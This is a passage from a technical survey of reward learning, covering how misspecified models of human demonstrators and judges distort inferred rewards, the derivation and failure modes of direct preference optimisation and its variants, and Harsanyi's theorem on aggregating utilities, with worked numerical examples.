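The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, but fairly modest assumptions may be enough. If people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random, the courier isn't minimising his return. If we know his rewards on some days, for instance because he cares only about his pay and we have seen his payslips, we can learn how he plans from those days and then infer his rewards on other days. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that we can infer the rest from data once we make minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward. They call these assumptions *normative assumptions* because we can't learn them from behaviour, however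 much we observe. They also point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people presumably share such assumptions already.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated demonstrators with various biases planned. They assumed either that they knew the rewards in some tasks or that the demonstrators were close to optimal. Learning how the demonstrators planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned only approximately, and the approximation lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

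Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and infer from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The rewards in these two explanations are exact opposites. If we could see that her decision depended on her cards and not on Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. To see this in a human brain, we would need to know which activity represents the cards.

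### Which errors are harmless

Most methods assume a specific planner, so in practice it matters more how far the demonstrator can depart from it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, gives exact conditions on this departure for the standard models. We can call a departure harmless if the inferred reward function still has the right optimal policies.

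A wrong β is usually harmless. If the courier's β is 2, he takes x with probability 0.881, and an observer who assumes a β of 1 infers rewards that are twice their true size. Doubling every reward changes no optimal policy. But if the observer has already fixed the rewards for x and y at their true values of 0 and 1, the error affects only his estimate of the delivery's reward, which becomes 3 instead of 2. The observer will then predict that the courier keeps going to u until the chance of a flood reaches 67%, when the true threshold is 50%.

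Ramachandran and Amir's model, which assumes logit choice on ordinary long-run values, is robust to many other errors. An observer who uses it concludes that the most frequent action in each state has the highest long-run value. The inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes the best action most often, whatever the exact probabilities.

The soft-optimal model doesn't have this property. Suppose two customers at u are worth 2 each, the courier can serve only one, and the short trip is worth 1.7. If he chooses by Ramachandran and Amir's rule, he takes x 57% of the time and serves the two customers equally often. An observer who assumes the soft Bellman equation thinks the choice of two customers adds log 2, or 0.69, to the value of going to u. The observer therefore values each customer at only 1.31 and concludes that y is the best action, even though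 x is better and the courier takes it more often.

Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that the standard models do not in general tolerate a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2024 they analysed small errors and found that a very mild mismatch can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, a courier who takes x on 50.1% of days behaves almost exactly like one who takes it on 49.9%, but the first prefers x and the second prefers y. We cannot dismiss this difference as trivial unless we know β, because a very erratic courier might care a lot about which trip he makes.

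### Couriers who give in to temptation

Most methods assume *exponential* discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor γ. Many behavioural studies suggest that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better. Under one version, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, so each further step of delay reduces its value by a smaller proportion.

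Suppose the courier has k = 2 and plans his route one step before he reaches s. The short trip's reward of 1 is one step away and worth 1/3 to him, while the delivery's reward of 2 is two steps away and worth 2/5, so he plans to go to u. When he reaches s, the short trip is worth 1 and the delivery only 2/3, so he takes y. No constant discount factor fits both his plan and his action. An observer who sees only the action and assumes exponential discounting may conclude that he never wanted to go to u.

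In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled people who face temptation, for use in inverse reinforcement learning. A *naive* person expects to stick to the plan and then gives in. A *sophisticated* person sees this coming and may take a longer route to avoid the temptation. Such a detour is informative, because a person happy to take the short route would have no reason to make it. They also gave human participants the same observations as the model, and the participants likewise explained some choices as lapses rather than preferences.

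Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to find the optimal policy, even if the observer knows how they discount. For example, the courier with k = 2 takes y whenever the delivery is worth less than 3. If it is worth 2, he planned a step earlier to go to u, and if it is worth 0.5, he planned to make the short trip. An observer who sees only that he takes y cannot tell which he had planned.

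### Partial return or regret

To learn from comparisons, the observer needs a model of the judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare clips by their partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubted this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

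Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by their *regret*, which is how much expected return the actions gave up compared with acting optimally. Let V*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Then

regret of a clip = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the clip, and the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

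1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁)).

In the courier's case V*(s) is 2, so x has a regret of 0 and y has a regret of 1. Someone who judges by regret prefers the clip of x with probability 0.731, while someone who judges by partial return prefers the clip of y with the same probability. If the judge uses regret and the learner assumes partial return, the learner concludes that the reward for x itself is 1 higher than the reward for y, when it is 1 lower.

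The two judges also treat luck differently. Suppose the road floods one day in five. Taking x is still the best decision, with an expected return of 1.6, so a clip of it has no regret even if it shows the courier stuck in the water. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and how they are asked.

Unlimited comparisons by regret provably determine which policies are optimal, whether or not the judge makes errors. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. These clips rank highest, so the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each state.

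Comparisons by partial return can fail to do this if the judge makes no errors, or if the clips all have the same length but whole trajectories vary in length. Knox and colleagues add that if the clips are one step long and the discount factor is unknown, the comparisons give no information about how heavily to weight later rewards.

Under Skalse and colleagues' conditions, with noisy answers, segments of every length and a known discount factor, a judge's comparisons determine the reward completely if she uses partial return, but establish only that x + u − y = 1 if she uses regret. The trips of a soft-optimal courier also establish only this equation.

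### What people did in the grid world

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed each step's payoff by a dollar or two. Participants learned these payoffs, practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

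The regret model predicted held-out answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the typical probability given to people's actual answers was 57%, 54% and 50% respectively, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position.

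Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best policy for each. With batches of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, though the regret model usually still scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, and without these it did worse than a van moving at random.

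Regret is less practical to use because it depends on the optimal policy, which changes each time the learner adjusts the rewards. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again each time by approximating the optimal values with those of policies prepared in advance. This is manageable on a small grid but harder in larger tasks. Their participants had also learned the true payoffs before judging, which made it possible to calculate regret but is unlike most uses of the method.

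### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that methods based on partial return work so well. Bradley Knox and several co-authors offered an explanation in a 2023 follow-up. When people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, it learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as a reward. For the courier, the advantage is 0 for x, −1 for y and 0 for the action at u. These numbers are a shaped version of the true rewards, so a machine that maximises their sum correctly takes x.

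The main danger is that comparisons of single steps don't determine the constant added to every score. If every score is 2 lower, the trip through u returns −4 and the short trip −3, so the machine takes y. If the constant is too high, the machine may instead avoid finishing, in tasks where it can. One remedy is to compare clips that continue past the end of the task, counting each step after the end as 0. Another is to take the action with the highest score in each state, which requires no planning and works whatever the constant is.

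Like other shaped rewards, the advantages can also lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes.

### What the judge expects the machine to do

Someone who judges by regret assumes that the machine will act optimally after the clip ends. Suppose a judge knows that the delivery at u is worth 2, but expects the machine to fail 60% of the time and earn nothing. Going to u is then worth 0.8 to her, and she prefers the clip of y with probability 0.55. A learner that has the correct rewards for x and y, but assumes she expects perfect deliveries, will estimate the delivery's value at 0.8 instead of 2.

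Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy the judge expects the machine to follow. They argue that the judge is right to take clumsiness into account if the machine really will be clumsy, because her answers then steer it towards trips it can manage. Ideal beliefs are those that lead to the best policy after training. If her answers are free of noise and the machine follows them exactly, an error of δ in her belief about the value of one action in one state lowers the expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the bound is 100δ, so the guarantee is weak in tasks with a long horizon.

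In simulations, a program acted as the judge and gave the answers, while an agent crossed a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time. When this fraction was 0, 0.3 or 0.5, the agent did best if the judge assumed the correct fraction. At 0.1, however, the average return was 3.11 when the judge wrongly assumed perfect play, compared with 1.47 when it assumed the correct fraction.

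Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs affect people's answers. Participants compared clips of a simulated self-driving car, one in which it saved time and one in which it drove more cautiously. Beforehand, some had watched a video of the car driving well, some a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and some no video. The analysis included 46 people from each group, out of 259 participants in total, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video.

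The crashes may have changed people's beliefs about the car, but they may also have reminded people how much they care about safety. The researchers asked participants which skills the car should learn, and the answers suggest that those who saw the crashes thought less of its driving. This supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges typical examples of the machine's current behaviour, but they did not train a machine on people's answers to see whether this helps.

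### Limited attention

A judge may also overlook the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. In Xing's model,

log-odds of A over B = η + β (u(A) − u(B)),

where β measures how much attention the judge pays to this pair. The *default* η covers influences that have nothing to do with the difference in utility, such as the order or format of the answers.

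If people choose A over B with probability 0.731, the log-odds are 1. A may be better by 1, with β = 1, or better by 2, with β = 0.5. B may even be better by 1, with β = 1, if A gets a default of 2 for appearing first. Xing proves that any utilities and any amounts of attention can fit the data exactly if each pair's default is set to the observed log-odds minus the log-odds due to utility and attention. Choices alone therefore cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. If there are no defaults and the judge's attention is always above zero, the choices reveal which option in each pair is better, but not by how much.

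This result depends on a free parameter for every comparison, as do the planners that fit any reward. Sensible restrictions reduce the ambiguity. For example, showing each pair in both orders reveals how much the order matters.

Uneven attention can reverse the ranking that a Bradley-Terry model produces. In Xing's example, the chooser's utilities for the three options are 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in utility | β | People choose the better option |
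|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but B's advantage over C is obvious and A's advantages take effort to notice. In one such case, most people choose the better option in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives A a utility of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, so it ranks B first. More answers would not correct the ranking. Even with the right model and a known β, halving people's attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to find out which option is better.

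Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. The log-odds summed around loops of models differed from zero by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores fits. The difference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker when ties count as half a win (p = 0.06). It could also come from differences between voters or prompts, or from the near-copies that Bakshi and colleagues studied, so it is not strong evidence for the attention model in particular.

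A second dataset, from an earlier experiment, gives more direct evidence because the right answers are known. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as much as it affected others'. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This supports ResponseRank's use of response times, although judging angles is much simpler than judging a chatbot's answer.

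### Demonstrators who are still learning

Observers usually treat a person's policy as fixed, but someone exploring films may not yet know which kinds she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning what she likes.

One weak assumption, called *no regret*, is that the person's average shortfall from the best choice eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by copying her latest choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than hers. But no observer is guaranteed to learn more than which choice is best. If the person watches only thrillers, she may like comedies just as much or hate them, and the assumption allows both.

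An observer can learn more if the person chooses by logit on her current estimates and these estimates approach the truth. Suppose the courier at first thinks the delivery is worth 1, so he takes x half the time, and after 20 days learns that the delivery is really worth 2. If we know the rewards for x and y and use his average behaviour over 100 days, we will estimate the delivery at 1.78. Over 1,000 days the estimate rises to 1.98, because the first 20 days make up a smaller share of the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, for rewards in single choices and for long-run values in MDPs.

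The bound becomes weak when the person rarely takes some action, and the observer must know β. The assumption that the estimates approach the truth can also fail, since someone who gives up on comedies after one bad film may never find out that she would like most of them. The results are purely theoretical, and nobody has yet tested these methods on people.

### Changing how people judge

The regret model is the only remedy in this section that researchers have tested all the way from people's answers to the resulting policy. Another approach is to keep the learner's model and get people to answer as it assumes. In three studies with human participants in 2025, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people the partial return or regret of each clip, trained them to judge by one or the other, or changed the wording of the question. Each method moved people's answers towards the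 intended model. Showing a clip's regret requires already knowing the reward function, so only the training and the wording are practical when the reward is unknown.

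## Reading a reward off a policy: direct preference optimisation since 2023

Training a chatbot from comparisons usually takes two stages. Developers first train another large network to score answers, then have the chatbot write many answers and adjust it according to their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to skip the scoring network. Their method, DPO, works because one can recover a reward function from a policy that is optimal for it, up to a constant for each prompt.

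### The derivation

The second stage of the usual method starts from a reference model π⁰, typically the chatbot after training on demonstrations. For each prompt, the developer wants the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π⁰(y)),

where y runs over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. It penalises the chatbot for moving away from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The developer chooses β, which here sets the strength of the penalty and does not describe how consistently anyone chooses.

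The solution has the same form as the choices of someone who prefers to stay close to her habits:

π*(y) = π⁰(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π⁰(y) e^(r(y)/β).

To check this, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π⁰(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

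Nobody can compute Z for a chatbot, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another. Write m(y) for β log(π(y) / π⁰(y)), where π is now the chatbot in training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + e^−(m(y₁) − m(y₂))).

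DPO adjusts the chatbot to make people's recorded preferences as probable as possible. If someone preferred y₁, the loss for that comparison is

log(1 + e^−(m(y₁) − m(y₂))).

Suppose that A, B and C are the only possible answers to a prompt, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability in the reference model | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
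| Probability in the optimal policy | 0.529 | 0.292 | 0.179 |
| m | 0.973 | −0.027 | −1.027 |

The last row equals the reward minus log Z, which is 1.027 here.

Before training on comparisons of A and B, the chatbot is identical to the reference model, so m is 0 for both answers and the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 50%. Each time the judge prefers A, training raises the probability of A relative to B. Each update is weighted by the predicted probability of the opposite verdict. Once m(A) is 1 higher than m(B), a verdict for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.269 and a verdict for B narrows it with a weight of 0.731. Since the judge prefers A 73.1% of the time, these effects balance and the gap stays at 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the chatbot degenerate.

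In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than two-stage training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogues. Later results were less favourable. In a test reported by Zeng and colleagues, on questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with ties in the rest.

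### What the implied reward means

The reward that DPO implies, m(y), measures how much training has raised the probability of an answer, so it is zero for every answer before training starts. It also depends on the reference model. If we left the reference model out of the example and used only the logarithms of the optimal probabilities, A would be 0.59 better than B, and B 0.49 better than C, when both gaps should be 1.

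The constant for each prompt is arbitrary, as it is for any reward learned from comparisons of answers to the same prompt. It does not affect the optimal policy either, so Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ only in these constants as equivalent, and prove that DPO can represent each group of equivalent functions by a member for which Z = 1. Under this convention, the implied rewards for a prompt are all 0 whether its answers are all equally good or all equally bad, so we can't use them to find out which prompts the chatbot answers well.

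Dividing the implied reward among words is also risky. A chatbot writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token has its own share of m(y). By the soft Bellman equation, this share is the token's reward plus a potential-shaping term, which is the change the token makes to the long-run value of the text so far. A token may therefore have a large share only because it made a good ending likely.

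### The same inversion in econometrics

In 1993, Hotz and Miller inferred differences in long-run value from the logarithms of choice probabilities. DPO does this relative to a reference model. Economists infer rewards from the choice probabilities they observe, whereas DPO adjusts the probabilities until the rewards they imply fit people's comparisons.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed that four other methods from the two fields solve the same class of optimisation problem: maximum causal entropy, Rust's nested loops, Hotz and Miller's method, and its repeated version. They approximate the soft long-run values differently, which makes some of them much faster.

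Van der Laan and colleagues give a short proof that the logarithm of an observed policy, used earlier as the courier's reward function, always fits that policy. If r(s, a) = log π(a | s), the sum of e^r over the actions in each state is the sum of their probabilities, which is 1. The logarithm of this sum is 0, so every state has a value of 0 and future states add nothing to the value of any action. A soft-optimal agent then takes each action with probability e^r, which is π(a | s).

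Every chatbot, even one that writes nonsense, is optimal for its own implied reward, provided the reference model can produce the same answers. An implied reward is therefore no evidence that a chatbot reflects anyone's values. That evidence has to come from how well the reward predicts people's comparisons of answers.

### When the chatbot cannot represent the reward

The derivation assumes that the chatbot can assign any probabilities to its possible answers. Real chatbots have far fewer parameters than possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the chatbot can represent, with distance measured in a way that depends on how often people compared each pair of answers.

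Their example fits our three answers. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and the chatbot has a single parameter θ. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1, so raising B's probability always lowers A's. The table uses β = 1 and unlimited data from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
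| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equally many comparisons of each pair | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Two-stage training | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO fits the common comparison by raising B, which makes the best answer the least likely. The judges made no systematic errors, and more data of the same kind would not help. Two-stage training avoids this failure because a separate reward model can learn the true rewards, and the second stage then looks for the best policy the chatbot can represent.

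Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss that absorb the part of the reward the chatbot cannot represent. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did. The example does not show how often DPO makes a chatbot worse in practice, because their theory describes small departures from the reference model and a real chatbot is much more flexible than the single-parameter one in the example.

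### Answers that nobody compared

Even a chatbot without such restrictions can go wrong if the comparisons leave out some answers. Suppose people compare only A and B in the first example. Probabilities of 0.100, 0.055 and 0.845 for A, B and C then fit their judgments just as well as the optimal 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179. But the first set makes A, the preferred answer, less likely than in the reference model and gives most of the probability to C, the worst answer.

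A separate reward model's score for C would also be a guess, but the penalty in the second stage still limits how far the chatbot can move from the reference model. Zeng and colleagues give an extreme case in which the reference model never produces C. The penalty for producing C is then infinite, so a chatbot trained in two stages never produces it either. DPO's loss contains no such term for an answer outside the data, so a chatbot that gives C almost every time can still minimise it.

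### A disputed condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods agree only if the optimal policy gives the answer people prefer a higher probability than the alternative. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the worse answer. If people prefer A to B, but the reference model gives B a probability of 90% and A only 1%, then with β = 1 and a reward for A that is 1 higher, the optimal policy still favours B by odds of about 33 to 1, down from 90 to 1 in the reference model.

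But DPO produces the same odds. The predicted preference depends on how far the odds have moved from the reference model, and a move from 90 to 33 corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The derivation doesn't require A to end up more likely than B. Yang and colleagues also argue that training has little effect when the reference model is this far off, but each comparison starts with a weight of one half whatever the reference model favours. Their condition therefore determines when the optimal policy ranks two answers as people do, but has no bearing on whether the methods agree.

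It is still a useful warning, because a developer may see the loss fall while the chatbot continues to favour the worse answer. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that pushes the preferred answer ahead, and report better benchmark scores. The constraint changes the goal of both methods because it overrides the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### Preferences that are almost certain

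In 2023 Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out a problem with DPO when preferences are close to 100%. If people always prefer A to B, the log-odds are infinite, and DPO drives the probability of B to zero however strong the penalty is. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of one half each and the penalty's strength, β, is 5. The best policy produces A 71% of the time if people prefer A 99% of the time, but 100% of the time if they always prefer it.

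Many datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, so every recorded preference looks certain. A reward model that fitted these judgments perfectly would have infinite differences in reward, as direct preference optimisation can, and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy would have no effect. Azar and colleagues argued that reward models fit less closely in practice, which keeps the rewards finite and the penalty effective.

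Their alternative, IPO, uses the probability of winning in place of the log-odds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes it as maximising the chatbot's chance of beating an answer drawn from a fixed distribution, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the rival answers come from the reference model and the penalty is the same as before, the best policy gives A 52% of the time in both cases. The disadvantage is that an answer's score now depends on its rivals. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, the best answer changes with the mix of rivals.

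### Judges who do not follow Bradley-Terry

Both DPO and ordinary reward models assume that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far preferences depart from this assumption. They add the log-odds around loops of three answers, which gives zero when the assumption holds, and average the squares of the sums. They prove that a larger network can remove the error due to limited flexibility, but not the error due to nonzero sums. The problem Gopalan and colleagues describe arises even when the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so it is a separate source of error.

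Sometimes a reward function fits, but with a link other than the logit. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 6, 3 and 0, and judges answer at random 10% of the time. A learner that assumes a logit link will estimate that the reward gap between A and C is only 1.27 times the gap between A and B, when it is actually twice as large.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) leaves the link unknown and requires only that a larger difference in reward never make the better answer less likely to win. Many rewards and links can then fit one pair of answers, but three or more answers narrow them down. If two reward functions fit the same comparisons with different links, the differences in one must be an increasing function of the differences in the other. That function must preserve sums, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between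 B and C. If the answers provide enough distinct differences, the function can only multiply them all by the same number.

The unit of reward and the constant for each prompt remain unknown. Kallus makes the unit irrelevant by fixing how far the chatbot may move from the reference model on average, rather than fixing β. One of his three methods finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy and chooses the policy that fits best overall. He proves that this policy approaches the optimal one as the data grow, and tests the approach on simulated data and a small language model.

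These guarantees assume that the chatbot can represent the optimal policy, an assumption Gopalan and colleagues question. They also require the same link function for all prompts and pairs. This requirement fails when near-copies share their noise, or when differences are harder to notice in some pairs than in others.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) lets judges decline to choose, so the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B may add up to less than 1. It builds on work from the 1970s by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne, and replaces Debreu's requirement of a continuous range of options with lotteries between answers.

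Their axioms limit when people may abstain. People asked about indoor activities in Seoul in July might readily prefer either a zoo or a maze to a library. One axiom implies that they can then choose between the zoo and the maze. This is not always plausible, since someone may prefer either of two job offers to unemployment but be unable to choose between the offers. Another axiom requires that whenever people tend to prefer one option to another, a chain of easier comparisons connects the two.

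The main theorem is that any of the reward formulas and losses in a broad family is compatible with any choice model that satisfies the axioms. The family includes several popular variants of DPO, some of which correct for the length of answers. A developer can therefore use one of these losses without assuming a particular theory of how people choose. The theorem does not establish whether real judges satisfy the axioms.

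### Demonstrations as evidence of a reward

Demonstrations for a chatbot are good answers to prompts. Developers usually train the chatbot to reproduce them, which is behaviour cloning but is called *supervised fine-tuning* here. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as an MDP without a reward function. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The observer therefore knows the transitions exactly, so the problem in the flooding road example does not arise. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and programming, but for most other writing the reward has to come from human data.

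Zeng and colleagues learn a reward from the demonstrations by training a reward model to score each one above the chatbot's own answer to the same prompt. The chatbot then trains on this reward and writes new answers, and the two steps repeat. A simpler method, SPIN, applies DPO to the same pairs of demonstrations and chatbot answers, without a separate reward model.

With unlimited data and no restrictions on the models, the extra reward would add nothing. Every policy is optimal for its own implied reward, so requiring the chatbot to be optimal for some reward excludes no policy. The best fit is therefore the one cloning finds, and any advantage must come from how the models generalise from limited data. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot already trained on the demonstrations. The table gives its scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which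 a language model grades the answers.

| Method | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 5.37 | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 5.37 | 6.33 | 6.60 |

SPIN's collapse in the second round may be due as much to the training settings as to the method. The demonstrations also came from another language model, so the test shows that the method can extract more from model-written answers, but not that it recovers human values.

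### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Models are usually trained on demonstrations first and then on comparisons. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) shows that this amounts to adding two rewards, one from each dataset, even if one dataset is tiny. The paper proposes AIHF, which instead fits a single reward to both datasets.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A appears in 731 of 1,000 demonstrations but loses three of its four comparisons with B. With β = 1, two-stage training starts with a 73% probability for A, and the four comparisons reduce it to 48%. A joint fit that weights every observation equally gives 73%. If both datasets are large and favour A 73% of the time, two-stage training raises A's probability to 88%, while the joint fit keeps it at 73%. The joint fit is less sensitive to small samples,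 but a developer who wants the chatbot to do better than its demonstrators may prefer the 88%.

Zeng and colleagues compared reward models on RewardBench, which tests how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. A model trained on comparisons alone averaged 71.2% accuracy, and AIHF averaged 72.6%. Almost all the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by about one point.

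DPO's implied reward was right only 51.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, although it was trained on the same comparisons as the ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues cite a similar 2024 finding by Lin and colleagues that the implied reward generalises much worse than a separate reward model to data that differ from the training data.

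## One utility fitted to many people: results since 2023

Developers train a chatbot on comparisons from many people, but a Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single utility, as if one person had made every comparison. When people disagree, the fitted utility is some kind of compromise between them, and economists were arguing about such compromises long before chatbots existed.

### Adding up utilities

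Suppose Ann prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A. If we give Ann utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, and Ben 0 for A and 1 for B, both options have the same total. But utilities of 0 and 10 represent Ben's preferences equally well, and then B has the higher total. Adding a constant to all of Ben's utilities wouldn't affect the comparison, because it raises both totals equally. Changing their unit can affect it, and we can't infer how Ben's unit compares with Ann's from his choices between gambles, because those choices involve only his own outcomes.

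John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group can hardly avoid adding utilities all the same. He made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

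W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

The third assumption implies that W depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two gambles, and the same holds for the group. Other odds give weighted averages. W must therefore assign any weighted average of two lists the same weighted average of their values, and only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant does that.

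The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 and dividing his weight by 10 leaves the group's preferences unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how Ben's unit of utility compares with Ann's. Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that no observation could settle such a comparison. Harsanyi thought that people make these comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's place with that person's tastes. We may well do it this way, but an observer still has no way to check the result against choices.

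Peter Diamond challenged the second assumption in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney, only one is available, and the group considers it equally good to give it to either of them. Under the independence axiom, tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to Ann, although the toss seems fairer.

The noise scale in logit choice is a poor common unit for comparing people's utilities, because it gives a careful rater more weight than a careless one whose preferences are just as strong.

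### How much intensity shows

Suppose we can compare people after all, and everyone has the same amount of noise. 60% of raters favour A and 40% favour B.

| Utility gap for A's supporters | Utility gap for B's supporters | Average utility of A minus B | Logit raters choose A | Raters without noise choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | −1.94 | 32% | 60% |
| 2 | 50 | −18.8 | 53% | 60% |

In the first row, A's supporters hardly care and often pick B, while B's supporters almost always pick B. The pooled answers therefore favour B, which also has the higher average utility. In the second row, A's supporters have a utility gap of only 2 but pick A 88% of the time. B's supporters have a gap of 50, but they can pick B at most 100% of the time. The pooled answers therefore favour A, although B has a much higher average utility. If raters answered without any noise, their answers would show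 only how many people prefer each option.

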